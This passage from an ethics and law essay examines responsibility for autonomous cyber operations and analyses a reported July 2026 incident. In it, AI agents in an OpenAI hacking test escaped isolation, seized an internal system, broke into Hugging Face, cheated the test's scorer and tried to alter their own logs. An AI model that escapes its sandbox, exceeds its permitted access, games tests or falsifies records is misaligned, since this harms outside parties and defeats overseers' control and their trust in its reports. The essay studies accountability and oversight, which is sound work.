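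Her remedies therefore apply before anyone switches the system on. Legislatures should acquire more technical expertise and consider laws that limit how governments develop and use autonomous cyber tools. Civilian officials and lawyers from several ministries should help write the rules for using them. When she wrote, fully autonomous offensive systems were still speculative, and she warned that governments would not wait long for legislatures to act.

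Autonomy might even help legislators oversee cyber weapons. A general who decides in the middle of a crisis may never write down the reasons, but engineers must specify in advance when a program may strike back. A committee could read those rules in a closed session, ask how often the program had misidentified an attacker in trials, and insist on changes. This wouldn't work if the government refused to show the committee the rules.

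Nayak and colleagues go further and would require the legislature to vote before a government deploys an autonomous weapon that is allowed to attack civilian targets. This fits badly with their own finding that no system they studied is good enough for wholly civilian targets. A vote would not make an unlawful attack lawful, though it could make the government more accountable to its citizens.

### Just war and cyber operations

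In *What ethics has to do with the regulation of cyberwarfare*, Taddeo applies just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war, to cyber operations. Its principles are harder to apply when an attack causes no deaths or physical damage. For example, one principle requires a war to do more good than harm. If only deaths and physical damage count as harm, a cyber attack that causes neither will always pass, even if it destroys a database of rare historical records. Taddeo concludes that just war theory is necessary but not sufficient, and that people must also work out the moral importance of data and information systems. To apply Nayak and colleagues' formula, someone must therefore decide how much harm the loss of such records represents before judging whether an attack reaches the ratio R.

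Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, offer five principles for military uses of AI that involve no physical force, including offensive cyber operations. The use of AI must be justified and open to reversal; systems and procedures must be just and transparent; humans must remain morally responsible; humans must have meaningful control; and the systems must be reliable. They warn against following the principles "as an algorithm", because the principles can conflict and people will have to make different trade-offs in different situations.

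They do set a minimum for control. Someone must supervise the system, understand how it works and what it might do, and be able to "unplug" it in time. This rules out weapons that people release and then leave to run. NotPetya clearly fails, and showing this doesn't require weights or decimal scores. As with SecODD's time limits, someone still has to judge how quickly a person must be able to stop the system.

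Taddeo and colleagues combine two approaches to assigning responsibility. The "linear" approach follows the chain of command and holds decision-makers responsible for unwanted results, including unpredictable ones, provided they had adequate training and information about the system. The "radial" approach covers harms that arise when many people's innocent actions combine. It holds everyone in the network fully responsible, whatever their intentions, to give them all a reason to be more careful.

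The linear approach is easier to defend, because an informed commander who chooses an unpredictable weapon knowingly takes a risk. The radial approach may well make people more careful, but that doesn't show that they deserve blame. It would treat a junior programmer who did everything right the same as the official who approved the operation. The radial approach is more plausible if responsibility means having to explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again, which is closer to Kiener's view that people can owe an answer without being at fault.

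In her later book, Taddeo develops the idea of knowingly taking a risk into what she calls a "moral gambit". According to Modern Diplomacy's review, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), people who use an autonomous weapon accept responsibility in advance for both its intended and unintended effects. Taddeo thinks this may be acceptable for non-lethal systems, but not for lethal ones, because that would be gambling with human lives.

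Cyber weapons are hard to classify as lethal or non-lethal. Triton contained no explosives, but it attacked the systems that prevent disasters at a petrochemical plant. WannaCry encrypted files, including some that belonged to hospitals. An official who accepts responsibility for a "non-lethal" worm is relying on a prediction about which computers it will reach and what those computers do. If the prediction is wrong, people who never agreed to the risk may die.

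## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No human had ordered the attack, but people at OpenAI had made several choices that allowed it to happen.

### The course of events

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got past the restrictions.

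*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when OpenAI asked them to investigate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers to the test by cheating. Most often, they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers.

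The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
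| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
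| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

### Switching safeguards off

OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards on its public models because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. If a model refuses to attack, the test shows little about how well it could attack. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the safeguards, since the results help it decide what protection a model needs before release. Whoever planned the tests presumably had the authority to make that choice.

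They also had much of the information they needed to see the danger. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the test rewarded it for breaking into computers. According to Forlini, ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning capacity than its customers get. The agents behaved worst when they had an apparently impossible task and plenty of time. OpenAI had isolated them partly to prevent unauthorised outside connections, so it had foreseen the general kind of harm, though perhaps not that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

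Safeguards were removed because a filter that blocked attacks would have spoiled the measurement, but somebody could still have monitored the agents without interfering. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* adds that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Those researchers apparently lacked the authority to insist on monitoring. Someone else had decided or assumed that a supposedly sealed environment needed less of it.

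### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The word "advised" leaves it unclear who had authority. Perhaps the on-call staff could have stopped the run and chose not to. Or perhaps they could only make a recommendation, and someone more senior accepted it or never heard about it. The company's permissions would show who could stop the run, and its written procedures might show whose decision it was.

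The staff knew the agents were doing something nobody had planned, but they may not have known that a team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier. Signs of hacking are also less alarming during a hacking test than on an order server at night. Unlike the false alarm that the analyst acted on in the server case, this alarm was real, and the responders correctly identified its source but underestimated its seriousness.

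The staff could have had a reason to pause the run even if they thought an outside attack was unlikely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that pausing would have cost $50,000 and an attack on another company would have done $10 million of damage. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 0.5%. But if only one such alert in 1,000 led to an attack, pausing every time would cost $50 million for each attack prevented. To judge the advice fairly, an inquiry would have to find out how often the staff saw alerts like this one and how many proved harmless.

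### The restart on 7 July

By 5 July the agents had overloaded the internal service until it failed, and responders had found that the agents had gained administrator control over it. Staff took the service offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials, and spent that day and the next fixing the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI writes that the tests then "resumed", without saying who approved the restart.

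This decision is harder to excuse than the advice in June. Whoever made it knew that agents had seized part of the company's infrastructure, and could have kept the tests switched off while colleagues investigated. That staff had fixed every weakness they knew about would be a weak defence, because the agents had already found one that nobody knew about, which suggested they might find another.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But the responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent use it in May. Like the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, each group had only part of the understanding that control required.

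Whether this excuses the leaders depends on why they didn't know. They have a poor excuse if the responders sent them a report that they never read, and a better one if the responders left the message board out of the report. If the company had no reliable way to pass such findings up to them, the fault lies with whoever should have created one, and that may have been the same leaders. OpenAI has since said it is centralising its response to incidents.

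### Two lawsuits

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told a press conference that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because people can be responsible for failing to prevent actions they didn't direct.

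Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit that a legal nonprofit brought on 29 September. The nonprofit cites a California law, in force since January, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law thus rules out an excuse that Matthias would have accepted for some learning machines, but it doesn't make every developer liable. The nonprofit is suing under a computer crime law, and alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

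Bonta brought the state's own case on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. The first is unfair competition, which under California law includes unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

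The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself. They are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta could give that impression by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Investigators can count agents and incidents, but the court would have to decide what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000.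 If each of the 700 agents' parts in the attack were a separate violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million for the attack alone.

OpenAI replied that California "appears to single out" the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI also denies obstructing the state's investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe, Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

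No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026, and there seems to have been no significant filing since the original complaint. Bonta repeated in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

OpenAI's reply has some force as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. It is weaker as a defence of the testing, because a whole industry can be careless. The reply could even help the state if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, because OpenAI could then hardly say that nobody had foreseen it. If the laboratories identified it only afterwards, partly because of this attack, the reply does not show that OpenAI should have known.

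### Foreseeability and hindsight

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying the same. An event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable, since people may have good reason to expect an accident of a kind that has never happened before.

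Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked, but it was much easier to predict that agents in a hacking test might escape and attack somebody. People usually blame someone who fails to guard against a foreseeable kind of harm, such as a driver who speeds past a school, even if that person couldn't have foreseen the details. Bonta therefore has a good case on the broader description. But someone still has to judge how broad the description may be, because almost any disaster is foreseeable if described vaguely enough.

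Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that the company took the general danger seriously, but not that anyone there should have expected this test to go wrong. The 80 losses of control might be better evidence, depending on when they happened. Sixty before 7 July would have been a strong reason not to restart, but if that many came afterwards, they would be better evidence of how well OpenAI learned from the attack than of what it could have foreseen.

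The on-call staff had to judge the June alert without knowing what would follow, which made it harder to tell which warnings mattered. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Whether they should have done so also depends on how much care the staff owed to outsiders.

An experiment could reduce the effect of hindsight. Investigators could give experienced responders who don't recognise the case the information that was available on 27 June, mixed with records of harmless alerts, and ask which runs they would stop. If nine in ten stopped this run, hindsight would explain little of the criticism, but if only one in ten did, the on-call staff acted much as their peers would have. A similar exercise for 7 July would probably reflect worse on OpenAI, because the information would include a confirmed takeover of an internal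 system. The experiment would only measure what responders normally do, and a court could decide that the normal standard was too low.

### What the records can show

The agents' actions are well documented. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, which used them to study why agents had joined the attack. Some agents had tried to alter the logs of their own actions to deceive the scorer, so investigators would also need records that agents could not change, such as the signed records that Audita uses.

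Less is public about what people did. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which covers the attack but not the advice of 27 June or the discussions after the takeover on 5 July. To learn about those, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI, which has an interest in how they judge its staff. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

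Discovery in the lawsuit, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened, according to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Emails and meeting notes might show who approved the restart, what the responders had told them, and whether anyone objected. Much of this might stay secret if the parties settle before trial.

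If the emails showed that a manager had read about the message board on 6 July and restarted the tests anyway, that would settle what the manager knew. Most people would then agree that the manager acted wrongly, but their judgment would assume that a company may not expose strangers to such a risk to get a test result.

### Liability without a guilty person

California is suing OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, along with 100 unnamed defendants whom it may identify later. Its claims concern the company's practices and their effect on the public, so the state can win without proving that any particular employee deserves blame. This suits a case in which one team saw an agent reach the internet, another advised letting a run continue, and leaders who knew too little were in charge of the response. The court may have to decide whether OpenAI knew something if several employees each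 knew part of it, which is a legal question that cannot be settled from logs.

The nuisance claim also requires an open value judgment. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that unsafe testing does society too little good to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online. OpenAI can reply that it tests dangerous abilities to protect the public from them. Experts could estimate how often agents escape and how much the tests improve safeguards, but the judge would have to decide how much risk outsiders should bear for that benefit without being asked.

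Another advantage of suing the company is that it draws attention away from the on-call staff, who could easily become a moral crumple zone. But Bonta also said that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility, and a judgment against two organisations would not identify them.

Even if OpenAI loses, a moral gap may remain, depending on facts that a trial might reveal. If leaders understood the danger and restarted the tests because they were in a hurry, they are to blame and there is no gap. This would fit Bonta's accusation that OpenAI put growth and speed before safety. If everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, nobody is to blame, unless a company can be to blame when none of its members is. The court could still make OpenAI pay and improve its monitoring, but legal liability wouldn't make a reasonable mistake blameworthy. Gong would look for people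 who gave up control hoping to benefit personally, who might include whoever commissioned the tests.

On Kiener's view, OpenAI's people owe Hugging Face an answer in either case, because they had a duty to guard against this kind of harm. The company has partly given one by publishing its report and paying attention to what went wrong. Whoever approved the restart could give a fuller answer by explaining what they knew on 7 July and why they thought it was enough. The lawsuits may make that less likely for now, since anything they said publicly could help the other side in court.
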